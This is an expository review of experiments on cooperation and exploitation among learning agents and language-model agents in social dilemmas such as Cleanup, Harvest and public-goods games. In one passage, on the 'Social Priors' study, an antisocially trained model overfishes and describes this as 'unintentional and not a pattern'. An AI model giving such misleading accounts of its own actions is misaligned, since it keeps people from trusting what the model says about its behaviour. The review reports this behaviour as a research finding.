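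When agents specialise, it is hard to tell what a preference contributes. In the 2018 Cleanup experiment, two of the five guilty agents did most of the cleaning. Five agents that had become eaters in different runs would probably let the river clog up if they were put together, even though all five learned with the same guilt weight.

### Thirty agents, five at a time

McKee and colleagues tried to avoid this by training populations of 30 agents and drawing five at random for each 1,000-step episode, with 100 episodes running in parallel. The agents had different Social Value Orientations (SVOs). An SVO is an angle that describes how an agent would like rewards to fall between itself and others. The agent compares it with the angle it observes:

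θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = r − w × |θ_SVO − θ|

Here r is the agent's own reward, and w sets how much the preference matters. If everyone has earned the same, each agent observes an angle of 45°. An SVO of 75° is matched when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as the agent, and an SVO of 90° is matched when the agent earns nothing and the others earn something. An agent with an SVO of 0° isn't quite a selfish learner in this formula, because its learning signal falls slightly whenever the others earn anything.

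For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 populations in which all agents had the same SVO and 80 in which SVOs varied around a mean. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The table gives average collective returns and equality scores at the end of training:

| Population | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality |
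|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Varied, mean 15° | −0.1 | 0.34 | 553.4 | 0.90 |
| Varied, mean 30° | 2.0 | 0.40 | 658.7 | 0.94 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Varied, mean 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

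(The returns seem to be totals for all 30 agents, because the median returns that McKee and colleagues report for individual agents are about a thirtieth as large. If so, the best Cleanup populations earned about 65 per agent, or 323 per group of five.)

In Cleanup, returns barely changed up to a mean of 45°, then rose steeply. At 60°, the standard deviation across populations was 335.0, larger than the average return, so some populations probably learned to keep the river clean while others did not. At 75°, the varied populations earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most in total, but the reward was distributed very unequally among them. Their equality score of 0.29 is about what would result if nine of the 30 agents divided all the reward evenly and the other 21 got nothing. About one in seven random groups of five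 would then contain none of the nine.

McKee and colleagues attribute the inequality to the altruists' conflicting preferences. If every agent wants the others to earn more than it does, some agents still have to accept the reward. A few therefore specialise in eating, against their own preferences, and the rest in prosocial work. This happened even though McKee and colleagues also drew new groups each episode when they trained the uniform populations.

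The diverse populations that the results seem to favour were not mixtures of selfish and prosocial agents. The standard deviation of SVO within a population was only 5.6° to 11.3°. With a mean of 75° and the widest spread, nearly all agents would be above 50° and probably none would be near 0°. A population of 25 full altruists and five agents at 0° would have the same mean, but a standard deviation of about 34°. The rows of the table therefore mainly show what happens when everyone becomes more prosocial, and we can't infer from them how many prosocial agents a selfish majority needs.

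It is also unclear how much diversity itself contributed. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the varied populations' advantage over uniform altruists could come from their lower average SVO rather than the variation around it. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where varied populations earned 6.3 in Cleanup and 764.1 in HarvestPatch, compared with 1.1 and 665.9 for uniform populations. These differences are small relative to the spread in returns between populations. Comparing narrow and wide SVO distributions gives somewhat better evidence. In HarvestPatch, a wider distribution went with a slightly higher median return when the mean SVO was high (p = 0.030), but Cleanup showed no clear effect (p = 0.30).

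Small differences in preference affected who did the work. McKee and colleagues took one successful population per game, whose SVOs had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher SVOs cleaned more and more often left for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. Agents with higher SVOs also observed higher reward angles, meaning they earned less relative to their companions. Measured against the co-player baseline, the less prosocial agents therefore gained at the expense of the more prosocial ones, even though all were close to altruistic.

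### A selfish newcomer among frozen partners

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained four agents together in each of three two-player games. The agents had SVOs of −15° (mildly competitive), 0°, 60° and 75°. Half the episodes paired an agent with a copy of itself, and half paired it with another of the four. They then froze all four agents and trained a purely selfish newcomer against them.

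The players moved around a grid collecting cooperative and defecting tokens, and the mix each had collected determined the payoffs when they met:

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If a partner cooperates with probability q regardless of what the newcomer does, cooperating is better in Stag Hunt when q is above one half and in Chicken when q is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for any q. The newcomers largely learned to behave this way. In Stag Hunt, they tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and in Chicken they tended to do the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected against everyone.

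A varied group can therefore teach a selfish agent to respond to its partners, but in Chicken that means taking advantage of the cooperative ones. When a cooperator meets a defector, it earns 2 while the defector earns 5. The cooperator is exploited under the co-player baseline, which compares its payoff with its partner's, but not under the switching baseline, because it would earn 0 if it also defected. Greed without fear has also been found in Cleanup, so a selfish learner that had met both cleaners and free riders there might likewise learn to clean only when nobody else does.

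In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four frozen agents gave the newcomer no reason to cooperate, even though two of them were prosocial. Madhushani and colleagues explain that all four had learned unconditional strategies, so the newcomer's actions could not change how they treated it. Varying a group's composition helps in this game only if some members respond to what others do, as the tit-for-tat teacher did in Coins.

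Madhushani and colleagues also tested the newcomers against partners they had never met, from a set of test games called Melting Pot. Scores ran from 0 for the worst agent in each test to 1 for the best. Newcomers that had trained against the varied agents scored 0.876 in Stag Hunt, compared with 0.856 for newcomers trained against selfish agents only. They scored lower in Chicken (0.696 against 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 against 0.777). Madhushani and colleagues attribute the Chicken result to the test partners, most of which tended to defect. Against a partner that cooperates 40 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 and defecting 2.0, and the newcomers with selfish training cooperated more often with such partners. They do not explain the Prisoner's Dilemma result. Each score comes from only three training runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

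In a five-player game about eating different kinds of mushrooms, variety in training partners' skill affected newcomers' scores more than variety in their preferences. Newcomers scored 0.619 after training with partners with varied preferences and 0.612 after training with selfish ones. Adding earlier, less skilled versions of these partners raised the scores to 0.764 and 0.846, respectively.

### Preferences redrawn every episode

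Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave each agent new preferences in every episode. The method divides the agents at random into teams, including teams of one, and draws weights for how much an agent cares about each member of its team. Agent i then learns from

Σ_j T_ij × r_j, where the weights T_ij add up to 1

An agent in a team of one puts all the weight on its own reward, so it is a selfish learner for that episode. Each combination of team sizes is equally likely. Five agents can form seven combinations, of which one has five selfish agents, one has three, one has two, two have one and two have none. The same agent therefore learns both as a prosocial agent and as a selfish one, in groups with different numbers of each.

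The agents see only noisy versions of the weights, and each has its own level of uncertainty about every relationship. Baker reasons that an agent that can't tell whether another is a friend has to react to what the other does. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues earlier used a similar uncertainty to explain cooperation between rational players.

In the main test, two agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above for the one-ninth threshold. During training, the chance of another round was again 90 per cent. After training, Baker told both agents that neither cared about the other. They still cooperated, while agents that were selfish throughout training always defected. To check for reciprocity, Baker paired the trained agents with fixed partners. The trained agents defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. These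 results are averages over ten runs.

Changing details of the training had large effects:

| Change to the training | Result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Both agents see the same noisy weights and have the same uncertainty | Everyone defects |
| Both have the same uncertainty but see different noisy weights | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| No noise, and teammates share rewards equally | Reciprocity never develops |
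| No games against earlier versions of the agents | Reciprocity is much less stable |

Reciprocity required both randomised preferences and agents that knew different things about their relationship. Occasional games against past versions of themselves helped by exposing the agents to more varied behaviour. In a group of three, where any two might play while the third watched, agents learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others, but only with noise. Even then, they were far from perfect at distinguishing reliable partners from defectors.

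Baker's agents had stopped learning before these tests. They kept reciprocating when their preferences changed, but the tests don't show that they would still do so after further training with selfish rewards. Their original training did put some pressure against reciprocity, because with two agents half of all episodes involved no reward sharing. But in those episodes an agent was usually uncertain whether its partner's reward depended on its own.

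In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with randomised preferences reached collective returns comparable to those of earlier methods. Noise made no difference, so something other than uncertainty must explain their cooperation. They may have learned to clean in episodes with shared rewards and kept doing so in selfish ones. Baker reports only collective returns for these two games, which can't show whether the agents cooperated out of habit or reciprocity.

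The cooperation also does not always include everyone. In a game where three agents compete for enough food to keep only two alive, two of them learned to team up against the third, and a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

More recent work suggests that selfish learners may not need prosocial experience if their partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, each with a set probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. Across ten runs, they learned to cooperate with one another. They ended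 up defecting when they trained only against another learner or knew at the start whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues investigated this result in three further experiments. An agent trained against random fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. A second agent then learned to exploit this adaptability, pushing the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to exploit others in this way played each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

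This suggests another reading of Baker's result, that randomised preferences mattered mainly because they made behaviour more varied. Many of the random strategies in Weis's experiment respond to what the partner does, which also explains why its selfish agents fared better than Madhushani's newcomers. But Weis's experiment and Baker's main test both involved two players, and adapting is much easier with one partner than in a group of five.

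### Whether exploited preferences die out

In the other regimes, the experimenter keeps prosocial agents in the group however little they earn, but under selection their numbers depend on their earnings. In the token game with a = 0.4 and random groups of five, a contributor can expect 4 + 16p tokens and a free rider 10 + 16p, where p is the share of contributors in the whole population. Free riders can expect 6 more tokens whatever the value of p, so contributors disappear if agents with higher returns leave more copies.

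Contributors can spread if they meet one another often enough. Let s be the probability that a given companion of a contributor is also a contributor, minus the probability that a given companion of a free rider is a contributor. The contributor's advantage is then 16s − 6, which is positive if s exceeds 0.375.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, applied selection to agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents from a population of 50 played in each episode. A small neural network turned the recent or expected rewards of all five players into an extra reward for each agent. Selection changed the network's weights, and so the agents' preferences, slowly over generations, while the agents learned quickly with the preferences they had. The network could represent something close to guilt and envy, with weights found by selection instead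 of an experimenter's search.

Wang and colleagues expected individual selection in random groups to fail, as evolutionary theory predicts, and tried two alternatives. One grouped agents of similar cooperativeness, which raises s but requires an honest signal of how cooperative each agent is. In Cleanup, they used the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, they used how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that merely forages badly also looks cooperative.

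The other alternative gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. The policies controlling the players' actions still competed on individual returns. Wang and colleagues report that this arrangement resolves difficult dilemmas without hand-designed preferences. It works partly because no agent in an episode can have more selfish preferences than the others, so a prosocial minority never has to sustain cooperation.

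Prosocial learners can also survive individual selection if they change how selfish partners behave. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs in a repeated game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Each learner repeatedly tries a slightly altered strategy and keeps it if it serves the learner's objective. A selfish learner's objective is to raise its own payoff. A prosocial learner sometimes tries to raise the pair's total payoff and sometimes tries to narrow the gap between the two players' payoffs, and it does the latter more often when the gap is larger.

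Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs. When one of them was prosocial, most runs ended in cooperation. Under mutual defection the two learners' payoffs are equal, so the prosocial learner starts to cooperate occasionally to raise their combined payoff. As its partner gets ahead, it tries to reduce the difference in payoffs by making its cooperation conditional. Cooperating then becomes the selfish learner's best reply, and it starts to cooperate too.

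McAvoy and colleagues then let learning rules spread according to the payoffs they earned. The outcome depended on how long pairs learned before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over, because the prosocial learner had lost payoff by cooperating early but had not yet changed its partner's behaviour. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. With about 60 or more, prosocial learning won from any starting share. In simulations that compared payoffs after learning had finished, it spread from an initial share of 0.1 per cent.

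The kind of prosocial preference again determined the result. A learner that cared only about the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that cared only about equality ended up with the same low payoff as its partner. One that cared about both fairness and its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish learner. This last preference is the closest of the four to inequity aversion, so its poor result suggests that disliking unequal outcomes may not be enough to get a pair out of mutual defection.

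Selfish learning could persist in some versions of Chicken where taking turns gives the best outcome. Selfish pairs already reached a high total payoff in these games, and although they often divided it unfairly, selection responds only to average payoffs. This exception may matter for Cleanup, where selfish learners can also settle into an unequal division of labour. McAvoy and colleagues add that players in larger groups have less influence on one another.

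Even a successful preference can later erode. In Ahmed and Karlapalem's (2014) *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, agents always cooperate or always defect, but they can refuse a partner who has earned much more or much less than they have. The chance that agent i accepts agent j is

e^(−λ_i × |earnings of i − earnings of j|)

An agent with a higher λ is less likely to accept a partner whose earnings differ from its own. With λ = 0.5, it accepts a partner one point ahead or behind about 61 per cent of the time, and with λ = 5, less than 1 per cent. Each generation inherits both λ and the tendency to cooperate, with random changes. Only 10 per cent of agents cooperated at the start. A defector exploits its first few partners, but its higher earnings then set it apart. The cooperators it exploited are left with equal earnings, so they play with one another. Cooperators with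 a low λ kept accepting defectors and died out.

Cooperation then rose above 75 per cent, but it didn't last. Once nearly everyone cooperated, agents that refused partners only missed good games, so selection slightly favoured tolerance. In one run, the cooperators' average λ fell from 4.2 to 0.3 over 400 generations, and the share of cooperators fell from 84 to 8 per cent. Cooperation recovered only when chance produced a few intolerant cooperators again. It was steadier when agents played only with neighbours on a grid, but with or without the grid, it disappeared once the cost of cooperating reached half the benefit.

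### Training and testing in every composition

A more complete experiment would separate the effect of training together from the effect of who is present. One could train groups of five in Cleanup with 0 to 5 prosocial agents, using one preference such as guilt and ten groups for each number. One would then freeze the agents and assemble new groups with 0 to 5 prosocial members, drawing the members of each new group from different groups with the same training composition. Only 26 of the 36 combinations of training and new composition are possible, because groups trained with 0 or 5 prosocial agents contain only one type of agent.

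Different explanations of cooperation predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Each preference produces a policy that works in any company | Returns depend on the test composition and not on the training composition |
| Agents adapted to particular companions | Returns fall when strangers with the same preferences replace the original companions |
| Agents adapted to a certain number of prosocial companions | Returns stay high among strangers, but only if that number is unchanged |
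| Agents locked into roles | Returns depend on how many trained cleaners are present, whatever their preferences |
| Prosocial companions taught selfish agents to cooperate | Five selfish agents from mixed groups cooperate with one another |

Tests with frozen agents can be misleading, however. In Harvest, selfish agents that trained with an envious punisher might still limit their harvesting in a group without one, because they can no longer learn that the fines have stopped. A second stage should therefore let all agents resume learning in some groups and only the selfish agents in others. If the selfish agents' restraint depended on the punisher, it should then fade.

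To measure exploitation, the experiment would have to record extrinsic returns separately for prosocial and selfish agents. For the switching baseline, it could retrain one prosocial agent with a selfish learning signal while the other agents stay frozen. The change in that agent's extrinsic return would show how much it had been giving up in that group by being prosocial.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) trained cooperators and defectors that never change type but can learn how to move. One test placed cooperators that had trained with learning defectors among defectors that moved at random. Over ten training runs, average welfare was 2,022 with the random defectors and 1,977 with the original ones, and the cooperators clustered more strongly after the swap. Their learned behaviour evidently didn't depend on the companions they had trained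 with, but the test changed only the defectors' behaviour, not the number of each type.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) combines collective and selfish strategies written by language models in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for each mix. Guo and colleagues compared the same language models in uniform and mixed groups. Both studies vary the group's composition during testing, but not which agents trained together.

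## Mixed groups of language models

Developers train language models to predict huge amounts of text, and then to act as assistants, before the models play these games. In most experiments with groups of language models, the networks stay fixed, and the models adapt only through the text they receive on each turn, which contains the rules, recent events and sometimes their own notes. Nobody has set an α or a β for them, so "prosocial" can only describe how a model behaves. A model that cleans a river may be following a hint in its instructions, or it may predict that cleaning will get it more apples.

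*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) included an experiment in which a selfish newcomer joined a group of language models sharing a resource. Later studies have mixed models from different developers and varied how many of them cooperate.

### Five different models in Cleanup and Harvest

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published tests of five-member groups in variants of Cleanup and Harvest. Each episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each trial starts with a fully polluted river or a full orchard. The models have to discover some of the rules. To clean, a model must pick up two tools in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 possible orders do anything. Waste comes in three shades. One tool turns dark waste medium, another turns medium waste light, and others remove light waste. In the Harvest variant, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness. The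 models can't talk to one another, and after each trial they condense their notes into a short list for the next.

The instructions state that only the apples a model eats itself count towards its score. They also explain that cleaning helps everyone and, in the Harvest variant, that a patch eaten bare never recovers. The models therefore start with information that the learning agents in earlier experiments had to discover.

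Guo and colleagues first tested each model in a team of five copies. These are the results for the five models that later played together:

| Model | Cells cleared or lightened in first 50 steps (Cleanup) | Step of first apple (Cleanup) | Points per agent (Harvest) | Points per apple (Harvest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 47 | 13.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 18 | 74 | 10.2 | 0.73 |
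| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 179 | 9.3 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | 188 | 8.9 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | 153 | 8.6 | 0.63 |

The Cleanup columns are team averages over trials 2 to 5. In Harvest, agents in the Opus 5.5 team earned 32 per cent more than those in the GPT-6-Sol team. About half of the difference came from eating more apples, roughly 16 each compared with 14, and the rest from eating them when they were worth more.

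Even identical copies split into cleaners and free riders. In one trial with five copies of GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, one copy ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. In nearly every team, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. One agent wrote after a successful trial, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

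Guo and colleagues then formed a group of five different models. In the Cleanup variant, Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model group except the all-Opus 5.5 one, but Opus 5.5 itself earned far less than it had among its own copies.

In the Harvest variant, Opus 5.5 still tried to eat apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed group stripped the orchard as quickly as the other models' own teams did, and Opus 5.5 earned no more than the others in its group.

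Opus 5.5 also tried punishment in Harvest, and noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. The beam in this variant takes no points and only sends the target back to a starting place for 12 steps. If an agent earns about 9 points before the orchard runs bare around step 65, it misses out on roughly 2 points when hit, compared with a loss of 50 in the original game. The Cleanup variant has no way to punish.

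The difference between the two games matches the payoffs that Guo and colleagues measured by giving copies of GPT-6-Luna fixed roles. In Cleanup, but not in Harvest, a lone cooperator scored higher than it would have by defecting. A far-sighted selfish player might therefore also clean the river in Cleanup and strip the orchard in Harvest. Opus 5.5 may just have been better than the other models at working out which actions raised its own score. Even in groups of its own copies, its agents mostly concluded from the third trial onwards that sparing apples wasn't worthwhile.

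### Whether Opus 5.5 was exploited

Opus 5.5 earned less in a mixed team than in a team of its own copies, and Guo and colleagues therefore describe it as paying for the public good. But that comparison measures the effect of less helpful teammates, which would lower almost any agent's earnings. The three baselines for exploitation lead to different conclusions.

By the co-player baseline, Opus 5.5 was probably exploited. Guo and colleagues report that the models that cleaned least gained the most, although this could mean that they improved most over their own teams' results rather than that they had the highest returns. By the all-defect baseline, Opus 5.5 almost certainly wasn't exploited, because no agent can eat if none of them clean.

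Measuring the switching baseline would require a run in which Opus 5.5 stopped cleaning while the others kept playing, and Guo and colleagues did not do one. The GPT-6-Luna roles suggest that a lone cleaner would lose by stopping. But Opus 5.5 was not always the only cleaner. In one episode, its notes describe three other models turning dark waste into medium and medium into light, and it chose to specialise in clearing the light waste. If those three had been willing to clear the light waste too, Opus 5.5 might have gained by going to the orchard.

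This division of labour also affects how much of the work Opus 5.5 seems to have done. Guo and colleagues measure an agent's cleaning by the number of waste cells it clears. If a cell counts only once it has become water, the agent that does the last step gets all the credit, even if others prepared the cell. Opus 5.5's growing share of the cleaning may therefore partly reflect which job it chose.

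Opus 5.5 was by far the fastest of the five models at getting a river clean, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its willingness to clean from the effect of its skill. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the other four models with a different fifth member, which would show how much the group depended on Opus 5.5. DeepSeek and Qwen had also cleaned less over time in their own teams, so we can't say that Opus 5.5's effort caused them to stop.

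These results rest on three episodes per game. Each episode had its own map and hidden rules, and the models changed places between episodes. The five trials within an episode aren't independent, because the models carry their notes from one trial to the next. Even if all three episodes pointed the same way, that would be weak evidence, because they would agree one time in four by chance if either direction were equally likely.

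### Changing the share of cooperative strategies

Guo and colleagues tested mixed groups of only one composition. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* covers every share of collective and selfish strategies. For each game, each of three models wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies and translated them into code. The strategies can respond to how many others cooperated in the previous round.

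In a 20-round public-goods game with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini, the group's return stayed high until the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 per cent, and then collapsed. Many of the collective strategies were evidently conditional cooperators, which stopped contributing when too few others did. With strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, returns remained good even in entirely selfish groups, because its selfish strategies cooperated more often before the last round.

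The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. If exactly 40 per cent of players contribute one token each, everyone receives 0.8 tokens, so a contributor ends up with less than the 1 token it would have if nobody contributed. Contributors would then count as exploited under all three baselines and have good reason to withdraw.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table gives the final share of users with collective strategies and the group's return on a scale from the worst possible (0) to the best (100):

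| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Return, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Return, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Cooperation held up better in small groups in two of the games, probably because some groups of four contained only collective strategies and did very well. But the public-goods comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size. A contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64, so a contributor also loses nearly twice as much per token in the larger group.

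In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had models play directly instead of writing strategies. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a known probability that everyone loses the units they have left. The study tested every pair of five models in a total of 1,500 games, with one model filling one to five of the six places and the other filling the rest.

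When players had each given exactly 2 units per round, a single partner that stopped contributing in the last round often left the group short of its target, with 118 units in the pool. If the chance of disaster is 90 per cent, that partner keeps 2.2 units on average, slightly more than the others' 2.0 but far less than the 20 that all six would have kept if it had contributed its last 2.

One generous member can make up a small shortfall like this for the whole group. If one player had given 4 units instead of 2 in a single round, the group would have reached 120, leaving that player with 18 units and its partner with 22. That player would count as exploited under the co-player baseline but not under the switching baseline, because if it had not given the extra 2 units, it could have expected to keep only 2.

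Which model selection favoured depended on population size. In a population of one group of six, copying higher earners favoured the model that contributed least, because a model that contributes less than its groupmates always earns more than they do. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. A model that causes its groups to fail lowers its own average earnings, and in a larger population it competes with players outside those groups.

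### Containing one defector

A cooperative majority can sometimes restrain a single defector. In the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that defected completely on its own joined four Claude models, and the group maintained 99.5 per cent cooperation over 20 rounds. In mixtures of five model families without an elected manager, Qwen and Grok drifted towards contributing nothing whenever both were present. The paper concludes that one defector in five is manageable but two are too many without an enforcer.

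However, the number of defectors doesn't fully explain these results. Without a manager, cooperation was at least 9 percentage points lower in every mixture that contained Qwen, including the one without Grok. It was only half a point lower in the mixture with Grok but no Qwen. So whether a group can limit the damage from one defector depends on which model defects and probably also on the other four models.

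Four cooperative models did much worse in a shared fishery. In *Social Priors* (2026), a group of five models kept a lake productive for 12 months in all five runs. When one of the five was replaced with a model trained to be antisocial, none of the 15 resulting groups reached month 12, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. In one run, the antisocial model overfished repeatedly while calling this "unintentional and not a pattern", and the lake collapsed a month later. A contribution game gives everyone new tokens each round, so the other players have time to respond to a defector, whereas an exhausted lake or orchard does not recover in time.

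*SODE* (2026) instead tested whether cooperators can influence others, using the resilient cooperators of Mao and colleagues. It compared groups without these players to groups where they made up 40 per cent. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, cooperated more when resilient cooperators were present. Ordinary instruction-following models showed weak or inconsistent differences between the two kinds of group. The study tested only these two shares, which is too few to locate a threshold like the 10 per cent in the earlier simulation.

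### Reasoning models as free riders

Reasoning models had looked much less cooperative a year earlier. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public-goods game. In each round, each copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute.

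| Model | Type | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

More reasoning did not consistently reduce cooperation. The o1 models often justified giving nothing by pointing out that it maximised their own payoff, but average contributions by o3-mini rose with reasoning effort. The results for high effort and for o1-preview come from a single run each. In the mixed groups of Guo and colleagues, Opus 5.5 did the most cleaning with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek almost stopped cleaning with its reasoning mode off.

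The models also rarely used punishment. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, but no language model punished as often as it rewarded. A group of such models might therefore lack an enforcer even when spending 1 token on punishment removes 3 from the target. Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the study can't show how an ordinary model would fare among reasoning models.

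### Training a model to cooperate without being exploited

Piche and colleagues did train the models' networks, which brings their work closest to the earlier experiments with learning agents. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on language models from several families, with each copy learning from its own reward, and all of the models became greedy. In the coin-splitting game with messages, the models learned to report their private information honestly and then claim every coin.

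Training on both players' total reward produced cooperators that greedy models could exploit. The method that worked better, Advantage Alignment, makes a model's cooperation depend on how it has fared. In ordinary training, the weight on an action is its advantage A_t, meaning how much better things went than expected. Advantage Alignment changes the weight to

A_t + w × A′_t × (discounted sum of the model's own earlier advantages)

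where A′_t is the partner's advantage and w sets the strength of the added term. If the model has been doing well, the term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The model thus learns to reciprocate without anyone labelling moves as cooperative. Calculating the term requires access to the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards.

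The average rewards in the coin game show how much protection this gave:

| First model | Second model | First model's reward | Second model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on total reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

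A greedy partner still exploits the reciprocating model by all three baselines, but the model scores only 1.3 points less than it would by being greedy itself, compared with 10 points less for a model trained on total reward. The reciprocating models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators (last row).

Training with varied partners again raised scores. In the game with several kinds of items and no messages, models that sometimes trained against earlier versions of themselves averaged 111 points. Models trained without those partners averaged 83, about what greedy players earn. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and training a model from another family with the same settings failed completely. All the games had two players, so a reciprocating model could respond to its partner without harming anyone else.

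### Programs that control the whole group

A language model can also write the program that controls the agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write such a program for ten agents in Cleanup and then improve it three times. Between attempts, the models received only the average reward in one condition. In the other, they also received measures such as equality and sustainability.

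The extra measures raised the efficiency of Gemini's programs from 1.79 to 2.75 reward units per step and their equality from 0.13 to 0.54. According to Gallego, too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward, but the extra measures distinguish the two. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because cleaners give up reward and the eaters benefit. With this information, the models wrote programs that adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution.

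All ten agents run the same program, however, so there is no selfish minority or majority. A program may leave some agents worse off by assigning them to the river, but they cannot change strategy in response. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, describes cooperation in this setting as the result of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The method shows that language models can design a good division of labour, but self-interested agents would still need a reason to accept their parts.

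### Wording, memory and familiar games

These results may depend less on who is in the group than on how the experimenter presents the game. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) compared neutral versions of two-player games with moral ones, such as a story about two companies deciding whether to respect users' privacy. GPT-4o cooperated 20 per cent of the time in the neutral versions and 68 per cent in the moral ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 33 and 76 per cent.

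Such large changes make it hard to assign any model a fixed level of prosociality, but the models' ranking by cooperation changed little. Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were the least cooperative of the nine in both versions, at 0 and 1 per cent in the neutral version and 8 and 15 per cent in the moral one. Wording appears to shift all the models in the same direction without removing the differences between them.

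Instructions about the goal may affect contributions more than the moral tone of the prompt. Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed even when there was no risk of disaster and contributing could only lose them money. Neutral wording did not change this, but telling the models that only their own payoff mattered lowered most models' contributions. Several models identified the more profitable option when asked separately, but kept contributing the same amount. Part of what looks like prosocial behaviour may therefore be a habit of splitting a target equally.

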